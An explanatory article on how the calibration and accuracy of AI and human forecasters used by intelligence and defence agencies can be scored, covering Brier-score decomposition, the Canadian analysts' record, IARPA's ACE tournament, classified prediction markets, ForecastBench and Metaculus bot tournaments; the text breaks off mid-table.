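# Checking the calibration of AI forecasters used by intelligence and defence agencies

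## Why secret forecasts are hard to score

An AI forecaster is a language model, or a system built around one, that gives a probability for a stated future event, such as a 15% chance that two neighbouring armies will exchange fire before the end of March. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, though nobody yet knows how far that success extends to other kinds of question.

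Intelligence and defence agencies make forecasts, and they are adopting language models quickly. An official deciding whether to trust an AI forecaster would normally ask for its record, a list of the probabilities it gave and what then happened. In classified work that list is often hard to compile, because another government may be hiding the event, the event may happen only once in a generation, or the forecast may have led to action that prevented it.

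### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run inside a program that takes them through a long research process with prompts and tools. Alexander (2026) calls this program a "scaffold" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. These systems do what *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls judgmental forecasting, which means weighing news, past experience and logic when the information does not fit neatly into a statistical model.

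*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system. It starts with a yes-or-no question, a forecast date and a resolution date. Resolving a question means officially establishing whether the event happened, and whoever does this is the adjudicator. At each step, the language model receives the question and the material gathered so far, then writes a short summary that gives its current probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and what remains uncertain. It also picks an action, such as searching the web, opening a page, fetching a data series or submitting a final answer. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, for at most ten steps.

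The program runs the process five times and averages the answers. On one question that Murphy traces, every run began at 50%, but the forecasts then diverged as different searches found different evidence, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Where a prediction market covers the same question, the system also gets the market price as a starting point, which Murphy found improves its scores substantially. A classified question will usually have no public market price.

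It is hard to tell when to believe a model without knowing how its past forecasts turned out. Ji (2026), in *Competence-Gated Pooling of Language Models and Priors for Event Forecasting*, asked when a language model adds anything to an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. Across four models of the Qwen family, the models' stated confidence did not reliably identify the cases where they beat the outside forecast. Past results on resolved questions were a better guide to when to ignore the model.

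### What the scores measure

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies: events that a forecaster puts at 20% should happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

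$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability for event $i$ and $o_i$ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose there are ten border wars, and in four of them the two sides sign a ceasefire within a month. The base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen, is 40%. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives each war a 40% chance of a ceasefire. Each ceasefire adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the total squared error and each failure adds 0.4² = 0.16, so the total is 2.4 and the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.24. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the events given a 40% chance happened. But the forecasts don't help an official with only one team of observers decide where to send it.

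Other forecasters could do better or worse on the same ten wars. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that splits the Brier score into parts:

$$\bar{B} = \text{variance} - \text{discrimination} + \text{calibration error}$$

The variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and no forecaster can change it. The other two parts are calculated by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's actual frequency and the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency. Both averages weight each group by its size.

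| Forecaster | Answers | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 40% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Informed | 60% for five wars (three ceasefires), 20% for five (one ceasefire) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | the same two groups, at 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Timid | 70% for the four ceasefires, 30% for the six failures | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

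The overconfident forecaster sorted the wars exactly as well as the informed one, yet scores worse than someone who knows only the base rate. The timid forecaster is badly calibrated but has by far the best score. An agency that noticed the pattern could correct the timid forecaster's answers by moving each one further from 50%. No such adjustment would help the base-rate forecaster, whose answers don't show which wars are more likely. Good calibration is therefore weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than it sounds.

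Ten forecasts are also far too few to test calibration. If five events each have a true chance of 60%, exactly three of them happen only about 35% of the time, so even an ideal forecaster would usually look somewhat miscalibrated.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the event. If the true belief is $q$ and the stated probability is $p$, the expected score is

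$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is lowest when $p = q$. An analyst who believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.21; inflating the answer to 90% raises that to 0.25. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the plain gap between probability and outcome, without the squaring, the same analyst would do best by claiming 100%.

### Secret, rare, or changed by the forecast

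All of these calculations require that the outcomes are known, that there are many of them, and that the forecasts did not influence them. Intelligence questions can fail to meet any of these conditions.

Secrecy makes it hard to check a forecast about whether a foreign state has decided to build a nuclear weapon. As Martin points out in *AI and expertise*, published in the CIA's journal, a US policymaker cannot be in the room for another country's deliberations, so the government recruits sources who have access to them. The adjudicator then depends on much the same sources as the forecaster. If a source is lying, the forecast and the recorded outcome can both be wrong but match, which gives the forecast an excellent score.

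Mandel and Barnes quote a real forecast of this type, edited to remove sensitive details. An analyst gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would take a strategic decision to launch an offensive war within six months. An invasion would have shown that one of them had taken that decision, but six months without one would be much weaker evidence that neither had, because a government can decide on war in the second month and drop the plan in the fifth.

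Rare events make forecasts hard to score even when everyone can see the outcome. Seismometers detect nuclear tests and the news reports coups, but few of either happen. Suppose an AI forecaster puts the yearly chance of a coup at 1% in each of 100 stable countries, and a year passes without one. If 1% is right for every country and the cases are independent, the probability of a year with no coups is about 37%. If the true figure is 2%, the probability is still about 13%. A year without a coup is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than twice that.

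The Brier score is not much help for detecting errors in forecasts of very rare events. Murphy's system, for example, limits its final forecasts to between 2% and 98%. If an event has a true probability of one in a thousand, a forecast of 2% is twenty times too high but worsens the expected score by less than 0.0004.

Forecasts can also change the event they predict. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 70% chance that a country will attack its neighbour, the neighbour mobilises, and the attacker decides against it. The forecast's squared error is 0.49. A rival forecast of 10% would have had a better score, 0.01, but relying on it might have got people killed. The 70% could have been exactly right if nobody had acted on it, but an adjudicator cannot check what would have happened then. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that predictions are often attempts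 to shape the future.

### Two meanings of "no ground truth"

People often say that classified forecasting has no "ground truth", the evaluators' term for known correct answers. The phrase covers two situations that need quite different remedies.

In one of them, nobody the agency can ask knows the outcome. A foreign leader may know what the inner circle decided, but an adjudicator can't ask them. An outcome can also be unknown when nobody is hiding it. In a call for proposals that closed in August 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought a system to forecast conflict up to two weeks ahead in regions where data are sparse, partly from local radio broadcasts. The target was a precision of at least 90%, meaning that at least 90% of predicted events happen. DARPA acknowledged that a system could reach high precision while missing a large share of the real events, and that measuring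 accuracy takes a complete picture of the conflict in a region. If a clash in a remote district reaches no database, a forecaster that missed it is not penalised.

Sometimes the outcome of a forecast is known, but the evaluator lacks the clearance to see it. An agency may have an intercepted order that settles the question, while the company that built the AI forecaster, or a university team studying it, may never learn that the order exists. A cleared adjudicator could score a few hundred forecasts in private and release only the totals. Mandel and Barnes did something similar with human analysts. Subject-matter experts tracked the outcomes of forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit, and the scores for 1,514 of them appeared in an open journal.

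A security clearance does not supply missing outcomes. An agency that declines to publish its record may be protecting a good one, or it may have no outcomes to report. Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. About 20% of the numerical forecasts in Mandel and Barnes's material had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough for anyone to judge whether it happened. Better-written questions would make many of those forecasts possible to score.

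A question can also move between categories. If a defector talks or an archive opens, a few cleared people can learn an outcome that nobody knew before. That may take decades, and by then the agency will have replaced the AI forecaster many times.

### Language models in the agencies

By 2024 thousands of analysts across the US intelligence community were using a ChatGPT-like application that drew on open-source data, according to an Associated Press interview with the CIA's chief technology officer (Fortune, 2024). The CIA's other language-model projects were secret. Adoption has sped up since. In an April 2026 speech, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (GovExec, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). In June a presidential memorandum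 ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster (Collins, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026). The National Security Agency has since planned a new mission centre for AI.

In prepared remarks for an Amazon Web Services summit on June 30, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and added that only people can decide which path to follow (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He did not mention AI-generated probabilities, but correcting course on forecasts requires outcomes to compare them with. The military is moving in a similar direction. According to a report in Insurance Journal (2026), the Pentagon's revised principles for choosing targets envision AI initiating action while humans monitor it.

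None of this shows an agency using an AI forecaster. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, runs *BENGAL*, a programme on the weaknesses of language models, which gives rapid summarising of multilingual material as an example of what the community wants from them. The contractor Rhombus told Fortune (2024) that it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, but it would not name the customers, and an alert need not carry a probability. DARPA's call is perhaps the clearest sign that officials want machine forecasts, but it requests a system that does not yet exist, and its targets are for precision, not calibration.

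As of December 2026, no intelligence or defence agency appears to have said publicly that it uses language models to produce probabilities. The case is therefore still partly hypothetical, although these agencies keep their projects secret, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Their current use of AI may also be closer to forecasting than it looks. Ellis said that the CIA's AI "coworkers" will help to draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. Analysts often word these conclusions with terms like "likely" or "very unlikely", for which US intelligence has an official scale of percentages. A model that drafts a judgment using one of these terms has in effect produced a probability, even if the agency doesn't consider it a forecaster.

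## What agencies found when they scored their analysts

Between March 2005 and December 2011, analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, and two experts from outside the division worked out which of the predicted events had happened. The secretariat writes assessments for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Mandel and Barnes scored the division's record, which is probably the best public evidence that an agency can check its own forecasts against outcomes. The forecasters were human, but an agency would have to follow much the same steps to check an AI forecaster.

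### The Canadian record

The unit's 15 analysts chose each probability from a fixed scale of nine values, from 0/10 to 10/10. Managers reviewed the forecasts, and the analysts usually consulted other specialists while drafting, so each number was closer to the unit's view than to one person's. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, and the finished versions that officials read used words such as "very unlikely" instead.

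The reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter of them explained something past or ongoing, and 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). The other 2,315 were plain predictions, and 1,943 of those had numerical probabilities. The rest used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to translate into numbers.

The two experts found a clear outcome for 1,562 of the numbered forecasts. To check their consistency, both judged the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90%. Mandel and Barnes then dropped 30 forecasts that teams had made and 18 with incomplete data, which left 1,514.

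They measured discrimination with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve comes from choosing a cutoff, say 60%, and treating every forecast above it as a prediction that the event will happen. Lowering the cutoff catches more of the real events but produces more false alarms. The curve plots the share of real events caught against the share of non-events wrongly predicted to happen, for every possible cutoff. The area under it is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect sorting. It equals the chance that, given a random event that happened and a random one that didn't, the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened, counting ties as half.

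The analysts' forecasts had an area under the ROC curve of 0.940. Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones, at 0.951 against 0.909. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting that an event will happen, and one below 50% as predicting that it won't, 94% of the analysts' forecasts were correct.

Their Brier score was 0.074, which splits up as follows:

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

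The variance was 0.240, as in the earlier example of the ten border wars, so someone who knew only the base rate would again have scored 0.24. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 0.182, or about 76%, and their calibration error raised it by only 0.016.

Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events the analysts considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect that a professional norm of caution is the cause, since analysts must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. Even so, the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

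### Correcting a timid forecaster

Moving a timid forecaster's answers further from 50% is a form of recalibration. Mandel and Barnes used this formula, where $f$ is the original probability and $t$ is the adjusted one:

$$t = \frac{f^{a}}{f^{a} + (1-f)^{a}}$$

When $a$ is 1, forecasts don't change, and larger values move forecasts further from 50%. Of the values tested, from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, 2.2 gave the lowest calibration error. At that setting, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92% and one of 25% about 8%, while 50% stays the same. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency (the square root of the calibration error) fell from 12.7% to 4.2%.

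The formula would lower the Brier score only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because it doesn't improve discrimination, which accounts for most of the score.

Recalibration can also discard useful information. The unit's scale doesn't include 92%, so Mandel and Barnes also tried moving each adjusted forecast to the nearest value the analysts could have chosen. This worked almost as well on average, with a typical gap of 4.6%, but it turns a nine in ten chance into certainty and a one in ten chance into zero. The forecast that gave a one in ten chance of a decision to launch an offensive war would become a statement that there would be no such decision, and an official responsible for defending the border would probably prefer the original.

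Mandel and Barnes chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the gain, so the correction might improve later forecasts less. They warn other agencies not to copy the value without first studying their own forecasters. Officials who have learned that a source is underconfident may already adjust for this themselves, and applying the formula as well would then correct the forecasts twice. An agency could use the same formula on an AI forecaster, which can produce enough forecasts to estimate $a$ fairly quickly, but it would probably need a new estimate whenever the underlying model changed.

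### How easy were the questions?

The main result excludes the 381 numbered forecasts with ambiguous outcomes. To check whether this had made the analysts look more accurate, Mandel and Barnes coded those outcomes as 0.25 if the event had mostly not happened, 0.75 if it mostly had, and 0.5 if the experts couldn't tell. With these forecasts included, the Brier score rose to 0.090.

This check is somewhat lenient, because even a forecast of complete certainty has a squared error of only 0.25 against an outcome of 0.5, whereas a certain forecast that turns out wrong scores 1. Under the harsher assumption that the analysts did no better on the ambiguous cases than someone who always answers 50%, their overall score would be about 0.11, still far better than the base-rate forecaster's 0.24. In a similar check, Mandel and Barnes assigned 50% to the predictions that had only words like "could",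 and got a score of 0.097.

The difficulty of the questions is a more serious problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts forecast poorly. Even the best of them explained only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, while the Canadian analysts explained 76%. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) said the two results were not comparable in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published with the Canadian study. Tetlock's experts were anonymous and had often forecast five years ahead or more. The Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 59% of which covered less than six months and 96% less than a year.

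Over half of the Canadian forecasts had a squared error of 0.01 or less, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only in hindsight, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what the experts were comparing them with. Their example is a question on whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without a clash, the question looks easy, even if one nervous junior officer could have started one. A forecaster who gave a clash a substantial probability may have understood the situation better than one who dismissed it.

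They also point out that the Brier score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad. An analyst who was wrong only once, about the outbreak of a world war, would have an excellent score.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a follow-up by the same Canadian researchers, examined whether easy topics explained the results. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used terms with numerical equivalents, such as "likely". Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgments, which are presumably not trivial, were as accurate as the rest. Near-certain forecasts, those at 5% or below or at 95% or above, were worse than the others at separating events from non-events. One might expect the opposite if the analysts had done well mainly by stating the obvious.

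That is decent evidence that the topics were not trivial. It does not show how the analysts compared with anyone else, because nobody else answered the same questions. A careful newspaper reader might have scored 0.08, or 0.20. A comparison requires different people to forecast the same events, and American intelligence agencies arranged this on a large scale.

### The tournament and the classified market

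From 2011 to 2015 IARPA ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* recounts that IARPA selected five university and industry teams to look for better ways to forecast. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to question them and combine their answers. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the intelligence community chose more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The official measure was the Brier score, accumulated over time, so a team did best by moving quickly towards the right answer without too many confident mistakes.

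The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped to lead. It beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Its most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 2%, became known as superforecasters. Tetlock and Mellers report that the best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar periods, though on different questions.

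Meanwhile, the intelligence community was running a prediction market on a classified network. Thousands of analysts could use play money to trade shares in possible events, and several hundred did so regularly. The price of a share served as the crowd's probability for that event. Some of the ACE questions also appeared on this market, so researchers could compare outsiders' forecasts with those of analysts who had access to secrets.

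The comparison led to a famous claim, reported by the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius in November 2013, that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, repeated a similar figure for years. Its white paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), for example, put the superforecasters' advantage at over 30%.

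The data support a narrower claim, that the Good Judgment Project's pooled forecasts beat the classified market. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared the two on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best method had an error score of about 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the market's 0.23. But two of Good Judgment's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later acknowledged that this method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary participants. The company has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They also note that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column must have relied mainly on something else.

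Much of the advantage seems to have come from how the project combined its forecasts. Its best method took recent forecasts from selected participants, gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results, and then moved the weighted average further from 50%. The project also ran an ordinary prediction market, with no such processing. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb, concluded that this public market performed about as well as the classified one. The simple average of the project's forecasts did noticeably worse than the classified market.

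Goldstein's team also identified the best method after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its lead. They replied that several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it.

The review raises a subtler problem with the score, which averaged the daily errors on each question and then averaged across questions. The Brier score is proper for a single forecast, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state their true belief. The daily average is not proper when an event can close a question early. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that a leader will fall on the tenth day of a 100-day question, and almost no chance of it on any other day. If the leader falls, the question closes and the first ten days make up the whole average. If not, those days make up only a tenth of it. The forecaster therefore expects the best score by stating about 53% for the first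 ten days instead of the 10% they believe. Good Judgment's forecasters earned rewards under this score, while the classified market used a different rule. Nobody seems to know how much this affected the comparison.

Even so, it is surprising that access to secrets gave the classified market no visible lead over a public one. Secrets may help less with such questions than people assume. Or the market may have used its analysts badly. In the discussion under Arb's review, the researcher Christian Ruhl points out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble, and that markets with few traders work poorly. The data don't establish which explanation is right, but they do show that the same kind of crowd can look ordinary or outstanding depending on how its answers are combined. Agencies should therefore also be wary of crediting an AI forecaster's score to the language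 model alone.

### Scoring what the reports said

Intelligence agencies mostly produce prose, which neither the market nor the tournament measured. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to score that prose in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They turned passages from 41 reports, which several agencies had written together between October 2012 and May 2014, into 99 questions with checkable outcomes. For instance, a warning that one group "might seek to confront" another's militia could become a question about whether fighting would kill at least 100 people within a week.

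The classified market supplied one set of probabilities. To get probabilities from the reports, the researchers had five experienced analysts read them. For each question they were given, the analysts first stated their own probability. They then read the report and stated the probability it implied, which the researchers called an imputed probability. Next, they adjusted this figure for recent events, and finally gave an updated probability of their own.

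The imputed probabilities missed the outcome by 0.416 on average, and the market's probabilities missed by 0.302. The market could draw on later news, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was smallest where the delay was longest, whereas fresher news should have widened it. Letting the readers consider recent events closed only a small part of the gap.

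Both sets of forecasts were also badly calibrated. Only eight of the 24 events that the reports put at around 70% happened, as did only four of the 15 that the market put in that range. The Canadian formula, which corrects for underconfidence by raising 70% to 87%, would have made these forecasts worse.

Only 18 of the 99 events happened. The plain gap between forecast and outcome rewards extreme answers, and on that measure someone who answered 0% every time would have missed by about 0.18 on average, far less than the market. On the Brier score, a constant forecast of 18%, the base rate, would have got about 0.15. A rough reconstruction from the counts in the calibration results gives about 0.14 for the market, barely better than the base rate, and 0.22 for the reports, which is clearly worse.

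This is a harsh standard, because nobody knew the base rate in advance. The base rate was probably low because warnings make up much of these reports. An analyst who writes that fighting "cannot be ruled out" may be doing the job well, even if a reader takes this to mean a 40% chance and no fighting occurs.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and doubted that the study had measured the reports. He counted each reader's forecast separately, so his figures differ from the reconstruction above.

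| Source of the probabilities | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report, as readers interpreted it | 0.252 |
| Report, adjusted by readers for recent events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view, after reading | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, the readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the market. Afterwards they were slightly more accurate, although that difference could be chance. This counts against the idea that the market won by pooling many people's forecasts. Mandel also found that readers' imputed probabilities correlated with their own opinions (0.52), and that the readers who forecast best also produced the most accurate imputations. In Mandel's view, the study had actually compared the market with five analysts doing a confusing task.

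Lehner and Stastny (2019) argue in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that such a correlation proves little. Suppose somebody predicts next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies out the predictions from a weather website. The two sets will be strongly correlated because both are higher in summer, even though the person's own predictions had no effect on the copying. A better test is whether imputed probabilities match the reader's own opinions more closely than they match other readers' opinions. They did, with an average correlation of 0.43 for the reader's own opinions and 0.26 for other readers'. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that the readers' own views account for about 12% of the variation.

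Lehner and Stastny also reject the assumption that each report had a true probability for readers to recover. Writers who put "fair chance" may have had nothing more exact in mind, so it is fairer to test a report by what readers take its words to mean.

They are right that Mandel's correlation exaggerates the bias, but they do not explain why lone readers did as well as the market, so the case for the market as a method remains weak. Mandel proposed a cleaner experiment, in which forecasts on the same questions would be collected from analysts and from the market. The analysts would work in the usual way, some using the official terms for probability and others using numbers.

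The disagreement among readers may matter more to an official than the comparison between methods. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a review of the Canadian research, likewise found that forecasts lose a good deal of accuracy when readers interpret words like "likely" for themselves. A report drafted by a language model would have the same problem. If the agency stored the model's numerical probability beside the wording, it could at least tell whether an error came from the forecast or the phrasing.

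### Why most agencies do not keep score

Few of these efforts changed how agencies work. ACE ended in 2015, and IARPA moved on to other programmes, including a Hybrid Forecasting Competition. American forecasting markets had been politically fragile from the start. The Pentagon had cancelled an earlier one, the Policy Analysis Market, a day after its announcement. The Economist article *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported that by April 2021 no US intelligence agency had an active forecasting tournament, though some continued in the Pentagon and elsewhere.

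The British government launched a forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, as America's were fading. The Economist describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on to predict whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date, or how far covid rates will fall. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, participants forecast anonymously, debate the questions on the site and can see how accurate their past predictions were.

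Tournaments of this kind test volunteers on questions written for the purpose. Scoring an agency's own reports is even rarer. Mandel and Irwin say that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know how good their forecasts are or which way they err. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, say the same of the US intelligence community, where many people defend the lack of tracking by claiming that scoring would be impossible or unwise. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, met similar resistance from officials, who preferred to have experienced reviewers criticise a report's reasoning.

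Some of the reluctance is about using numbers. Analysts told Lehner and Stastny that readers mistake a numerical probability for the result of a formal statistical analysis. Mandel and Barnes add that agencies don't routinely record outcomes and may be nervous about what a scorecard would reveal.

An AI forecaster would remove some of these obstacles, because it gives numbers on request and a bad score does not damage an analyst's career. Someone with a security clearance would still have to establish what happened. Two people in Canada did this for nearly two thousand forecasts, so the claim that it is impossible looks wrong, at least for forecasts like those.

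### The forecasts nobody scored

Mandel and Barnes's main results cover 1,514 of 2,315 plain predictions, or about 65%. In the follow-up, 56% were worded precisely enough to score. The American researchers lost far fewer, since only two of their original 105 questions were impossible to resolve. But they had picked passages that looked likely to yield checkable questions, and had written the resolution criteria for most of the questions in advance. An agency testing an AI forecaster could do the same, and would then lose few forecasts to vague wording.

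That approach narrows the test. Stastny and Lehner's sample rules for settling a question relied first on the BBC, Reuters and The Economist, with classified reports as a possible supplement. Although the forecasts were secret, many of the outcomes were in the news. A good record on such questions is only indirect evidence of how well analysts forecast events that never become public, and the forecasts that nobody can resolve may well be harder.

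Mandel and Barnes also did not score conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the Canadian judgments (roughly 580). If the stated condition never occurs, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. But an official deciding whether to impose sanctions or move troops needs to know what will probably happen in each case, and the Canadian scores don't measure how well the analysts forecast that.

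## What public tests of AI forecasters show

No agency appears to have published a scoring record like Canada's for an AI forecaster. The best evidence comes from public tests, mainly the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Both use questions about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were close to the best humans on both. But their scores depend on the questions they answered and the help they had, and an agency's questions would differ in several ways.

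### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of political violence. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its average over the past year. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One from the same round was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September.

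On the main leaderboard, entrants can use web search, several models at once or any other aid. For market questions, the institute also gives them the market's price, usually as it stood ten days before the forecasts are due.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those who got easier questions. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event did not happen, the market's squared error is 0.64. An entrant who answered 70% has a squared error of 0.49. Subtracting the market's error gives an adjusted score of −0.15, which is good even though the forecast was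 badly wrong.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that treats each error as a sum:

$$\text{squared error}_{ij} = \text{forecaster}_i + \text{question}_j + \text{noise}$$

Researchers can indirectly compare a new model with superforecasters even if the two never answered the same question. To do this, they use the results of an old model that answered some questions alongside the superforecasters and others alongside the new model.

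The overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores. New entrants appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. A preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, lists them after about ten days. The longer wait seems justified. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had slipped below by mid-April.

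### Likely parity with the humans of 2024

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi, writes sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

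The institute tested whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's figure means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side, because a small or noisy sample can produce high p-values too.

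The institute's most important caveat is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Thirty-nine of them forecast once, on July 21 of that year. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 questions make up half of the superforecasters' overall score, and their 521 dataset questions make up the other half.

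On market questions, the comparison between 2024's human forecasters and 2026's AI systems depends entirely on market prices. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, and the difference gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220, on different questions. Cassi's task was harder if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, and easier if they have become less accurate. The market's average error on the whole pool of questions is lower, at about 0.077, but that could be because the questions were easier.

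The published figures can also mislead because they depend partly on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. Since March 2026 the institute has converted its scores to the Brier Index, on which perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50% every time earns 50. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score had not changed. By then the questions in the pool had become harder on average.

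Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the humans were not at their best. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, says they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the research behind superforecasting supports the point about teams. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters surveyed by the institute also objected that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

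The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which would settle some of this. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Fresh humans at Metaculus

Metaculus has newer human forecasts. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

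$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

A score of 0 is a tie. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
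|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
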